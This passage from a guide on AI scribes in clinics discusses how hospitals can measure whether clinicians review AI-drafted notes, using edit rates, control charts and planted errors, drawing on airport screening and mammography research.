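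The UC Davis pilot shows how easy it is to read too much into one figure. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and judged 94.7% free of serious errors. The other 19 each contained at least one, such as an instruction to start aspirin that the doctor never gave or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. Separate vendor data on 960 notes showed that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and signed 143 notes (14.9%) without editing them.

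*Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) cites the two results together as evidence that doctors stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Bala, an analyst who writes for a medical billing company, may be right about the danger, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The physicians gave 68% of the rated drafts a perfect score. If the two samples were similar, doctors edited at least 53% of all notes despite finding nothing wrong with them, and the 15% that nobody edited could all have been drafts that would have earned a perfect score.

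However, nobody checked whether the unedited notes were the ones without errors. The 94.7% figure also depends on the physicians whose attention is in question, since each rated drafts from her own visits, usually from memory a few hours later. If she overlooked an omission while rating a draft, it counted as sound.

The change rate can also fall over time because clinicians adapt how they use the software, even if they review its output as carefully as before. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Several described saying aloud what they would normally just see, such as a rash on the patient's right arm, so that the AI scribe would record it. Others used the AI only for the sections of the note they considered reliable.

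### What a high change rate can mean

A clinician may rewrite a draft because it is wrong, because she writes differently, or because she does not trust the AI. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors, yet they gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. The ratings make it unlikely that they edited so heavily because the drafts were unsafe, although only three of these specialists took part and the notes they edited were not necessarily the ones they rated.

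In the Irvine interviews, 17 of the 30 clinicians mentioned editing to keep the record accurate, but more mentioned other reasons. Billing, legal or evidentiary needs came up with 25 clinicians, and making the note more professional or quicker to read came up with 26. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. These are counts of clinicians, and the interviewers prompted them with examples of edits, so the counts do not show how many edits each reason produced.

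Much of clinicians' editing of AI-drafted patient messages is shortening. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) wanted shorter, more direct answers, but they also made 43 additions of details the AI had left out, often advice relevant to the patient. A count of changed words gives a deleted pleasantry the same weight as an added warning of the same length.

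Drug warnings in older prescribing systems raise the same difficulty. Clinicians override most of them, with published rates ranging from about half to more than 90%. A 90% override rate could mean that clinicians are dismissing sound warnings, or that nine in ten warnings are irrelevant to the patient and clinicians are right to override them. Hospitals have often had to review individual overrides to find out, and they will need to do the same for AI recommendations.

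### Separating corrections from other edits

The obvious response is to count only meaningful changes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Most changed clinical content: 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medicines and 25.9% diagnoses (an edit could fall into several categories). In one edit, a doctor corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (BID means twice a day). Edits to terminology and style were much less common.

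This suggests that clinicians do far more than tidy the prose. But the researchers sampled only notes that had been edited, so the study gives no change rate, and they did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits were right. A doctor who adds "at night" to "cramping" has changed clinical content but may not have corrected an error.

A clinician's edit can improve a draft without correcting an AI error. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits recorded by Abridge's scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that the AI's input didn't support. For instance, a doctor might add a blood result that arrived after the visit. Such an edit gives no reason to think the scribe misheard anything, though it is good evidence that the doctor was thinking about the patient.

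Jeong and colleagues, most of whom have ties to Abridge, sort edits by whether they change clinical content, whether the AI had access to the new information, and whether most clinicians would want the change or it reflects one person's taste. The first two criteria are enough for most hospitals. An edit that changes clinical content using information the AI had probably corrects an AI error. If the AI lacked that information, the edit shows only that the reviewer was attentive.

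Some edits are hard to classify. When a doctor changes "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes", Guo and colleagues count it as language and style, but Jeong and colleagues count it as clinical. Either choice is defensible, but switching from one to the other would shift a hospital's meaningful change rate even if its doctors and AI stayed the same. Agreement between people is also limited. After training, the eight coders in the Irvine study reached a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

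### Setting up the tracking

1. **Log both versions.** Keep the draft as the clinician first saw it, the text she signed, the times she opened and signed it, and any draft she rejected. Record her specialty and seniority, the kind of visit, and the version of the AI. The contract should guarantee access to all of this: technical problems at the vendor left UC Davis with editing figures for only 13% of its notes.
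2. **Mark the differences.** Comparison software can find every inserted, deleted or replaced word. Somebody then has to choose a unit. The 713 edits in the Irvine study contained 1,804 separate word-level changes, so a hospital that counts changes one month and edits the next will be comparing different things.
3. **Classify the edits.** Write down in advance how to treat doubtful cases such as added hedges. Software can do a first sort, but two people should check a sample of its work.
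4. **Have experts look for true errors.** They should compare a random sample of drafts, including unedited ones, with the recording or the chart, and should not see the signed version until they have finished.
5. **Set a baseline.** About 20 weeks of figures, starting after clinicians have got used to the tool, are enough to show how much the rate normally varies.
6. **Chart the rate each week** and mark the date of every software update, new template and change of microphone.
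7. **Compare similar clinicians**, and look for other explanations before treating an unusual rate as a lapse.

For a tool that recommends a diagnosis or a dose, the log should also include the clinician's first decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording it along with the AI's result and the clinician's final decision. The hospital can then count how often she changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one. Without the first decision, the hospital can't distinguish a clinician who agreed with the AI all along from one who deferred to it. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, similarly argue for linking records of what the AI showed, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. They have not yet tested their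 proposed framework.

For patient messages, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) offers a way to predict how much editing a draft needs. An expert writes her own reply, and an AI model counts the pieces of content that the draft shares with it (matches), those a clinician would have to delete and those she would have to add:

**Edit score = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + deletions + additions)**

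A draft with six matches, two deletions and two additions scores 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. The researchers designed the score to compare AI models, but a hospital could also use it to check on reviewers. If experts' replies show that drafts need as much editing as six months ago, but clinicians now edit half as much, they are probably reading less closely.

### Checking the drafts nobody edited

Expert review takes the most time, because estimating a detection rate directly requires experts to find the errors in drafts and then check how many the clinicians corrected. At a 5% error rate, 300 drafts would contain about 15 errors, so an estimated detection rate of 30% would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Reducing that margin to nine points requires about 100 errors, or 2,000 drafts. If comparing each draft with a recording takes 15 minutes, the experts will need 500 hours.

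Checking only unedited drafts for errors is an easier way to answer the question that the UC Davis pilot left open. Suppose that 5% of all drafts contain a significant error, and that clinicians are equally likely to make stylistic edits to faulty and sound drafts. If they read carefully and correct 80% of the errors, only about 1% of the unedited drafts will contain one. If they sign the unedited drafts without reading them, the figure will be 5%.

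| Detection rate | Unedited drafts with an error | Expected in a sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 30% | 3.6% | 7 |
| 0% | 5.0% | 10 |

Reviewing 200 unedited drafts would take 50 hours. The result would usually distinguish careful readers from people who do not read at all, but it could not reliably separate the lower two rows. The experts will also find errors already in patients' records, so the hospital needs a way to correct them the same day. Planted errors can measure detection with far fewer drafts, because the hospital knows in advance where each error is.

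### How long a run without corrections has to be

A manager may notice that one doctor has not made a meaningful correction for weeks. Whether this should worry her depends on how many corrections a careful doctor would have made. With a 5% error rate and a detection rate of 80%, a doctor corrects a significant error in 4% of her notes and makes no such correction in the other 96%. If errors occur independently:

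**Chance of no corrections in n notes = (1 − error rate × detection rate)ⁿ**

If a doctor meaningfully corrects 4% of notes on average, the chance of making no such correction in 50 notes is 0.96^50, or about 13%. In a department of 100 equally careful doctors, about 13 would make no meaningful corrections in their next 50 notes. For 200 notes, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

| Error rate | Detection rate | None in 50 notes | None in 100 | None in 200 |
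|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 30% | 47% | 22% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 80% | 67% | 45% | 20% |

The bottom row shows why the manager shouldn't rely on the 0.03%. If the AI makes errors in only 1% of this doctor's notes, perhaps because her patients have simple problems, one in five careful doctors would correct nothing in 200 such notes. So the manager needs to know the error rate for this kind of visit before she can call a run of uncorrected notes suspicious.

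Counting smaller corrections gives an answer sooner. At UC Davis, 32% of rated drafts contained an error that the physician thought carried at least some risk. A doctor who corrected 80% of those drafts would change about 26% of her notes, and the chance that she would change none of 20 notes is 0.3%. But a reasonable doctor may leave a harmless error alone, such as a remark about the patient's ability to use a computer. A doctor who fixes small visible mistakes may also overlook an omission, so this test is better at identifying doctors who have stopped reading than at showing that a doctor reads well.

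### Spotting a failing model

The change rate is most useful when measured across the whole clinic. AI scribes change often, and *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) advises hospitals to track versions and keep evaluating a tool after introducing it. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, and the clinic's 20 doctors still catch 30% of errors. Each doctor reviews 50 drafts a week, so her corrections rise from about three every four weeks to about six, which she is unlikely to notice. Across the clinic, corrections rise from 15 a week to 30.

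A control chart shows whether such a rise is larger than chance would normally produce. It plots the rate each week between two limits:

**Limits = average rate ± 3 × √(average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ outputs that week)**

With an average of 1.5% and 1,000 drafts a week, the limits are about 0.35% and 2.65%, so a week with four to 26 corrections falls within them. After the update, the clinic's correction rate has roughly a three in four chance of exceeding the upper limit in the first week.

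The heart-sound experiment suggests that tracking how often clinicians change AI output can work even when few people say anything is wrong. In the last ten recordings, participants rejected the AI's answer 58% of the time, at least twice as often as in the first ten.

To save effort, the clinic might classify the edits in only 200 drafts a week. It would then expect three corrections, with an upper limit of eight. If the error rate doubled, the count would exceed that limit only about one week in seven. Having software classify every draft, with people checking a sample, would keep the chart sensitive. The clinic can also chart the share of signed drafts that nobody edited, which needs no classification. With 130 of 880 drafts unedited, the limits are about 11% and 18%, so a jump to 22% would stand out in the first week. The clinic would still have to find out whether the drafts had improved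 or doctors were reviewing them less carefully.

Slow changes need a second rule. If detection slips from 30% to 20%, corrections fall to about ten a week, which is still well above the lower limit of four, but most weeks would be below the old average. A common rule is to investigate after eight weeks in a row on the same side of that average, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

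Some failures would not show up on either chart. If an update made the scribe leave out more of what patients say, doctors might not notice, and corrections would stay level while missed errors rose. Only experts who check the recordings would find this.

### Comparing clinicians fairly

The table gives a starting point for investigating a change in the rate.

| What the chart shows | Explanations to consider | First check |
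|---|---|---|
| A sudden rise in every specialty | A software update, or drafts that have become longer | Compare drafts from before and after the change |
| A rise in one specialty | A new template or a new kind of patient | Classify that specialty's edits |
| A slow fall for everybody | Better drafts, clearer dictation or less scrutiny | Look for errors in unedited drafts |
| One clinician far below similar colleagues | Simple cases, good dictation or unread drafts | Reading times, then her notes against the recordings |
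| One clinician far above similar colleagues | Personal style, distrust or poor sound quality | Separate her corrections from her stylistic edits |

Clinicians using the same AI may not be getting equally good output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Edström and colleagues had 20 people scan the same five patients with an AI-assisted ultrasound machine. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who did the scan. Five patients are very few, but the same thing could easily happen with AI scribes. Several Irvine clinicians linked transcription errors to accents or unclear audio. A doctor whose speech the software handles badly will have more to correct, and one whose change rate looks excessive may simply be checking more carefully than colleagues.

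If trainees reject fewer AI recommendations than consultants do, they may be deferring to the AI, or they may be seeing more straightforward cases. The hospital should compare the two groups on the same kind of case and look at which recommendations each group rejected.

Control charts for individual doctors are also slow to show that someone has stopped reading the drafts. With 50 drafts a week and an average correction rate of 1.5%, the lower limit is below zero, so even a doctor who corrected nothing could never fall below it. She would have to review about 600 drafts, or 12 weeks' work, before a count of zero corrections would fall below the limit. Until then, her manager will learn more from a friendly conversation about a few of her notes than from the chart. Many clinicians will also see individual charts as surveillance, which is another reason to begin with figures for whole groups.

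### Targets, thresholds and vendors

If a hospital requires doctors to edit at least 90% of notes, a busy doctor can comply by deleting a comma from each. Counting only meaningful changes makes this harder, but she can still reword a symptom. A target for accepting AI text would instead reward doctors for signing notes without reading them. Kang and Zhang count accepted text as work the AI has saved the clinician, so the tool scores best on their measure when a doctor signs everything unread. They acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for high acceptance combined with almost no review time.

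Little evidence supports any particular threshold for change rates. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching trends in the shares of notes that physicians leave unedited or edit heavily, but they do not say what level of either should cause concern. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe the thresholds in their framework as illustrative. None of the editing studies tested whether notes are safer when clinicians change 9% of the words than when they change 5% or 20%. A hospital can reasonably use control limits to decide when to investigate, but not as a standard of good review, because they only show that a week was unusual.

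Vendors often have the best access to data on clinicians' edits. Abridge monitors edits, star ratings and comments, according to Developments Today's *AI in Hospitals Is Moving Faster Than Confidence in the Tools*. This is a sensible way to improve a product, and a vendor that serves many hospitals may spot a faulty update before any one of them does. But the vendor also chooses which figures to publish. Kang and Zhang list six items that any claim like theirs should report, then withhold several, including the share of delivered drafts that clinicians signed, how much of the finished notes the AI wrote, and how acceptance varied from note to note. They concede that readers therefore cannot tell whether clinicians accepted substantive clinical content or template text that they never meant to change.

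Their scribe also uses the patient's previous signed note to draft the next one. If a doctor misses a wrong dose in March, the same dose may appear in the June draft, and if she misses it again, it will count as accepted text. Training the AI on edits can also introduce errors. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits without filtering them, the models produced more content that their input did not support, because they had learned to add the kind of detail that only the doctor could have known.

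A hospital that relies on its vendor's monitoring should ask for at least four figures: the share of drafts that clinicians signed, the amounts of text they added and removed, the variation between clinicians, and the error rate that independent experts found in signed notes. If the hospital keeps its own copies of the drafts and recordings, it can calculate all four itself.

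## Planting known errors to test whether reviewers are looking

Planting errors lets a hospital measure how often its clinicians catch them, and avoids most of the 500 hours that an expert review of ordinary drafts might take. It might also make clinicians more alert, because people who expect to find mistakes may look harder for them. There is considerably better evidence that planted errors measure attention than that they improve it.

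### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security screeners have worked with planted targets for many years. They look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a bomb or a gun. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether the weapon was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it, since the bag may also contain a real threat. The software records every hit and miss.

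Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of these tests on average. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the projections (better than about five in six of her colleagues) had roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing, or about an 85% chance.

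The projections were easier to spot than the real items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners rated 600 projected images, and about a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. Some images contained visual artefacts, and others showed a weapon where no terrorist would put it because it would be so easy to find. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found a moderate correlation between projection scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another.

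Much less is known about whether projections make screeners better at finding real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. But governments classify the performance data, so outsiders can't easily check. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, scores on the projections rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images, up to 90% of which stayed in use from one year to the next.

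### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe the best-known demonstration, an artificial baggage-screening task that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets in the laboratory, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

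The prevalence effect seems to occur because, when targets are rare, people need more convincing before they report one and stop searching sooner. Rested people do this too, so the effect is different from vigilance decrement. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners inspected simulated bags for an hour and did no worse at the end than at the beginning, with or without breaks. But when the researchers changed how common threats were, the screeners changed how readily they reported one.

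Chen and Howe summarise several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Adding a second searcher helped little, because the second person tended to miss the same targets. Making people search for longer did not help either, which is a warning for any hospital that expects protected review time to work on its own. Adding common targets helped only if they belonged to the same category as the rare one. People got better at finding a rare tool when other tools appeared often, but putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

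Short bursts of practice worked best. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and took breaks from this search to do ten practice blocks of 40 bags. Half the practice bags contained a target, and people saw on screen whether they had been right. They no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

### Known cancers in routine mammograms

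Breast screening has the same problem. Radiologists in North America can expect only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women they screen, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this low rate leads radiologists to miss cancers they could otherwise see.

Researchers slipped 100 old mammograms under invented names into the ordinary reading list of an American hospital over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, and the other 50 came from women who had stayed free of it for at least two years. Fourteen radiologists read about eight of the cases each, and none reported recognising one. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a three-hour laboratory session.

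| | Routine reading | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The cancers missed in routine reading were visible. At least one laboratory reader found each of the 15, and all six readers found seven of them. (The 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers deliberately included some mammograms that an earlier radiologist had read as normal.)

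The laboratory readers also called more normal cases abnormal, though this difference could be chance. They might therefore have found more cancers simply because they were readier to report something. Psychologists separate this readiness from the ability to tell targets from everything else with a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

**d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of false alarms)**

Here z converts each percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. d′ is about 1.8 for the laboratory figures and about 1.4 for the routine figures. So the radiologists seem to have been both worse at telling cancer from normal tissue and slower to report it during routine work.

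The two settings also differed in that readers in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment and had no clinical work waiting. Evans and colleagues acknowledge these differences, but argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the laboratory session would have estimated the miss rate at less than half its value in routine work.

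This is a reason to be careful with the experiments on AI output, because the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages and those in the Pakistani trial knew they were in a study and worked on invented patients. Searches of PubMed and the web found no trial that planted errors in AI output during routine care, although one may exist. Other fields that depend on people checking AI may have the same gap. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies (2026)* proposes planting flaws to test the staff who review AI agents' work at AI companies, and notes that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test.

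### Whether planted targets improve detection

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments in which students searched for letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any extra false alarms. Scattering the extra displays through the task worked about as well as giving students practice displays in one block.

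The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. Eye-tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers planted most often. If a clinic plants only wrong doses, its doctors may therefore catch more wrong doses but miss omitted symptoms as often as before.

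In the fourth experiment, students found the more frequently planted letter 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% when the researchers planted nothing. Planted targets helped even when nobody pointed them out. Becker and colleagues still recommend pointing them out, partly because students who received no feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets and never learned that they had missed them.

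Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result with images that looked more like mammograms. Their volunteers, mostly undergraduates, searched for faint blurred discs on a noisy background. Planted discs raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Planting probably raised the share of real targets found compared with having two people read every image, which is normal practice in the Australian state of Victoria. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying the method in a clinic.

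The two sets of results may differ because a T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, while a blurred patch may or may not be a target. Some errors in AI output are like the T. If a draft gives a dose of 50 mg but the patient said "fifteen" on the recording, anyone who checks the recording can see the error. A debatable diagnosis is more like the blurred patch, so planting wrong diagnoses might only make doctors reject more correct ones.

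Professionals may also benefit more than students. Chen and Howe describe two studies that gave bursts of practice to airport screeners and to specialists who read cervical smears. Both groups became more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from everything else.

In all of these experiments, people searched images, so it is uncertain whether planted errors would have the same effect on someone reading a note. The experiments also planted targets at a far higher rate than a clinic could. Becker and colleagues' first experiment added one planted target for every five ordinary displays. At that rate, the clinic with 1,000 drafts a week would plant 200 errors alongside the 50 real ones.

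Planting ten errors a week is more realistic, but it would raise the share of drafts with a significant error only from 5% to about 6%, which reviewers would hardly notice. Airports can benefit more from a low rate because real weapons are so rare that the projections make up nearly all of the threats a screener sees. A clinic that plants errors in 1% of its drafts should expect to measure its clinicians' attention but not count on improving it.

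### A procedure for a clinic

The clinic first has to decide whether to use real or invented patients. For patient messages, it can invent both the patient and the message and attach a faulty draft reply, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If the clinician misses the error, no patient is harmed. The clinic can also send invented messages with sound drafts to see how often clinicians change something that was right. But doctors who know their patients may notice an unfamiliar name. With an ambient scribe, the error has to go into a real patient's note, because the doctor knows whom she has just seen.

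The steps below are for real patients' drafts. They adapt what airports and the mammography study did, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Tell everyone who reviews AI output that planting is about to start, roughly how often it will happen and what the clinic will do with the results. Keep secret only which drafts contain an error.
2. Build a library of realistic errors, beginning with mistakes that clinicians have already found in the tool's drafts. Two clinicians should confirm that a reviewer could catch each one from the recording, the chart or her memory of the visit.
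3. Have software choose about 1% of drafts at random and put one error into a copy of each. Keep the original draft as the master version. Leave out urgent messages and any draft that colleagues or patients can see before the clinician signs it.
4. Block signing or sending until the error is gone. The block has to cover every way out of the review screen, including phone apps, automatic filing, and links to the pharmacy and billing systems. If a draft is still unsigned at the end of the session, the software should swap in the original.
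5. Reveal the error as soon as the clinician corrects it or tries to sign. Show her the evidence against it, then restore the original draft and ask her to review that.
6. Record the kind of error, whether she caught it, how long she spent and whether she changed anything that was correct. Count rejected drafts separately, because she may have rejected one for its style without noticing the error.
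7. Every day, match the number of errors planted against the number removed. If one has reached a record, a patient or a colleague, stop all planting, correct the record and tell anyone affected. Don't restart until the cause is clear.

A clinic could organise the library by the four types of error that Taylor and colleagues looked for in scribes' notes in the UC Davis pilot: accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They also asked physicians to rate the possible harm from 0 to 5. The clinic could plant each type roughly as often as it occurs in its own drafts. Omissions deserve a large share. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports, and omissions were the most common type. The researchers also deliberately put 127 errors into reports, outside routine care, and warned that such errors cannot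 capture the full variety of real ones.

Restoring the original draft in the fifth step is easy to overlook. A doctor who has just found the planted error may feel she has passed the test and sign whatever remains. Buser and colleagues raise a similar concern about screeners, who may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no projection. The on-screen message should say that the original draft may still contain real errors.

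A block on signing can't stop clinicians from acting on every planted error. A doctor might read "50 mg" in a draft and tell a nurse to prepare it before signing anything. Errors should therefore be planted only in drafts that nobody will act on until the clinician signs. This rules out live diagnoses and treatment recommendations on a ward, where a simulated patient is a safer test.

### How many planted errors a result needs

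Suppose the clinic plants 20 errors and its doctors catch six. The detection rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could be very different. Statisticians have a standard formula for the 95% interval, where p is the share caught and n the number planted:

**95% interval = [p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)**

For six out of 20, this gives about 15% to 52%. The table shows how the interval narrows, and how long the clinic would need if it planted ten errors a week among 20 doctors, so that each doctor saw one every two weeks.

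| Errors caught | 95% interval | Time for the whole clinic | Time for one doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% | 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% | 10 weeks | Nearly 4 years |
| 120 of 400 | 26% to 35% | 40 weeks | More than 15 years |

The formula treats every planted error as an independent test. If some doctors catch nearly everything and others almost nothing, the clinic's interval will be somewhat wider than the formula gives, especially if a few doctors review most of the drafts.

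With 100 planted errors, a clinic can tell whether its doctors catch closer to a third of errors or two thirds. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45% between two periods, it needs about 160 planted errors before the change and 160 after it, which takes 32 weeks in total at ten a week.

Scores for individual doctors are much less useful. If all 20 doctors had the same true detection rate of 30% and each reviewed 20 planted errors, chance alone would lead about two of them to catch three or fewer and another two to catch nine or more. A manager would mistake the low scorers for careless doctors and the high scorers for excellent ones.

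The airport data lead to the same conclusion. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Screeners needed an average of 125 projections each to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for the individual. At one planted error every two weeks, collecting 214 results from one doctor would take more than eight years.

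The formula they used also works for small numbers, where r is the known reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old:

**New reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With 20 tests, k is 20 ÷ 125 = 0.16 and the reliability is about 0.27. If doctors differ from one another about as much as screeners do, nearly three quarters of the variation in their scores would be noise.

Reliability also falls if the planted errors are too easy. In the last six months of the airport data, screeners found so many of the projections that their scores bunched together near the top. Each screener would have had to see 728 projections for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.9, and none saw that many. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

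### Risk to patients

The most obvious objection is that a hospital should not put errors into patients' notes. If the clinic plants ten errors a week and its doctors miss 70% of them, about 364 a year will still be in the draft when a doctor tries to sign. If the block fails once in 1,000 attempts, one planted error will reach a record roughly every three years. The same clinic lets through 35 real errors a week, so even a slight improvement in detection would prevent far more errors than planting would cause.

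This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a patient has a stronger complaint about an error the hospital inserted on purpose than about one the software made. The clinic should test the block thoroughly on invented records before using it on a real one. It should also leave out errors that could kill somebody quickly, such as a tenfold overdose of insulin. Leaving these out makes planting safer, but the clinic won't learn how well its doctors catch the most dangerous mistakes. The clinic should tell patients that it tests its reviewers this way, perhaps in the notice explaining its use of AI.

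Using invented patients avoids nearly all of this risk. A hospital that uses AI for both messages and notes could reasonably begin with messages and move to notes only if the results justify it.

### Deception and the use of results against staff

Planting errors involves some deception, but reviewers can consent to it in advance. An ethics board approved the mammography study, and all 14 radiologists gave written consent. They still didn't recognise the inserted cases, so consent need not spoil the test. Airport screeners also know that projections measure their performance. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because they thought deceiving real radiologists would be impossible in practice.

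Testing staff without telling them about the programme would be hard to justify. They would almost certainly find out when the first planted error was revealed, and the hospital would have lost their goodwill after getting only one or two results.

Clinicians have better reason to worry about how their scores will be used. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results. In academic publishing, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race (2026)* describes how ICML, a machine-learning conference, put randomised watermarks in manuscripts to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers checked cases by hand and then imposed sanctions.

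A missed planted error is much weaker grounds for a sanction than the watermark, which was there to show that someone had broken a rule they had accepted. A doctor who misses a wrong dose may have read the draft carefully and still overlooked it, as most of the physicians in the message experiment overlooked each faulty reply. If doctors expect punishment, they may also warn one another about planted errors or change correct text to be safe, and the test would then be a poor measure of how carefully they review.

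The simplest protection is for the clinic to keep only department totals and show each doctor her own results in private. A manager who worries about one doctor can look at that doctor's notes directly.

Lawyers might want the results too. If a patient sues over a missed error, the patient's lawyer may ask how the doctor did on planted errors, or argue that the hospital knew its reviewers caught only, say, 30% of them and did nothing. Whether a court would allow this depends on local law, so the hospital should take legal advice before it records anything. Records without names offer some protection to individual doctors but not to the hospital, which will be in a difficult position if it finds a low detection rate and doesn't act on it. Some hospitals might prefer not to know their detection rate, but that wouldn't reduce the risk to their patients.

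### Lost trust, wasted time and a benefit that fades

Planted errors could make clinicians distrust a good tool. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, so a clinic can't expect much of that benefit without some loss of trust.

Whether this is bad depends on how much clinicians trusted the tool before. In the clinic with 1,000 drafts a week, they catch 15 errors and may conclude that 98.5% of drafts are sound, when the true figure is 95%. A reviewer who is shown a planted error she missed learns that her checking can miss errors. But if only 0.5% of drafts contained a real error, planting errors in another 1% would make the tool seem three times as bad as it is. Telling clinicians the tool's real error rate at each reveal should limit the harm.

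If we guess that a colleague needs 15 minutes to prepare and check each error, and the doctor needs two minutes for the reveal and second reading, planting 100 errors takes about 28 hours. Expert review takes far longer, but it finds the errors the AI really makes. If doctors catch 60% of planted errors but a smaller expert review suggests that they catch only about 30% of real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

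Any improvement in attention may also be short-lived. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of practice wears off over a few dozen trials, so a doctor who reviews 50 drafts a week could return to her old habits within days. Regular planting might sustain the effect, but the errors will become familiar, as the projected weapons may have done at the airport, and doctors will tell each other about them.

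The clinic can measure how well doctors catch errors without planting them all year. It could run a ten-week round twice a year, with new errors each time, and an extra round after a major software update. The second round should also reuse about a fifth of the errors from the first. If doctors catch many more of the reused errors than the new ones, they have learned to recognise the test.

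## Using AI to check and monitor clinicians

A hospital can plant errors to estimate how many real ones its clinicians miss, but this does not stop the real ones from reaching patients. An AI checker might stop some by reading each note after the doctor has reviewed it, comparing it with the recording of the visit, and warning her if something looks wrong. AI can also monitor the doctor by measuring how long she spends on each draft, tracking her eye movements, or looking for signs that she is tired.

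AI that checks a clinician's notes can flag possible errors that anyone can verify, such as a dose that does not match the recording. Monitoring produces claims about the clinician, such as that she was not paying attention, which are harder to verify and could damage her career. A hospital should decide separately whether to use AI for each purpose, even though both often rely on the same data. For example, a log of ignored warnings can help a hospital find useless warnings or careless doctors.

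### How a checker decides when to warn

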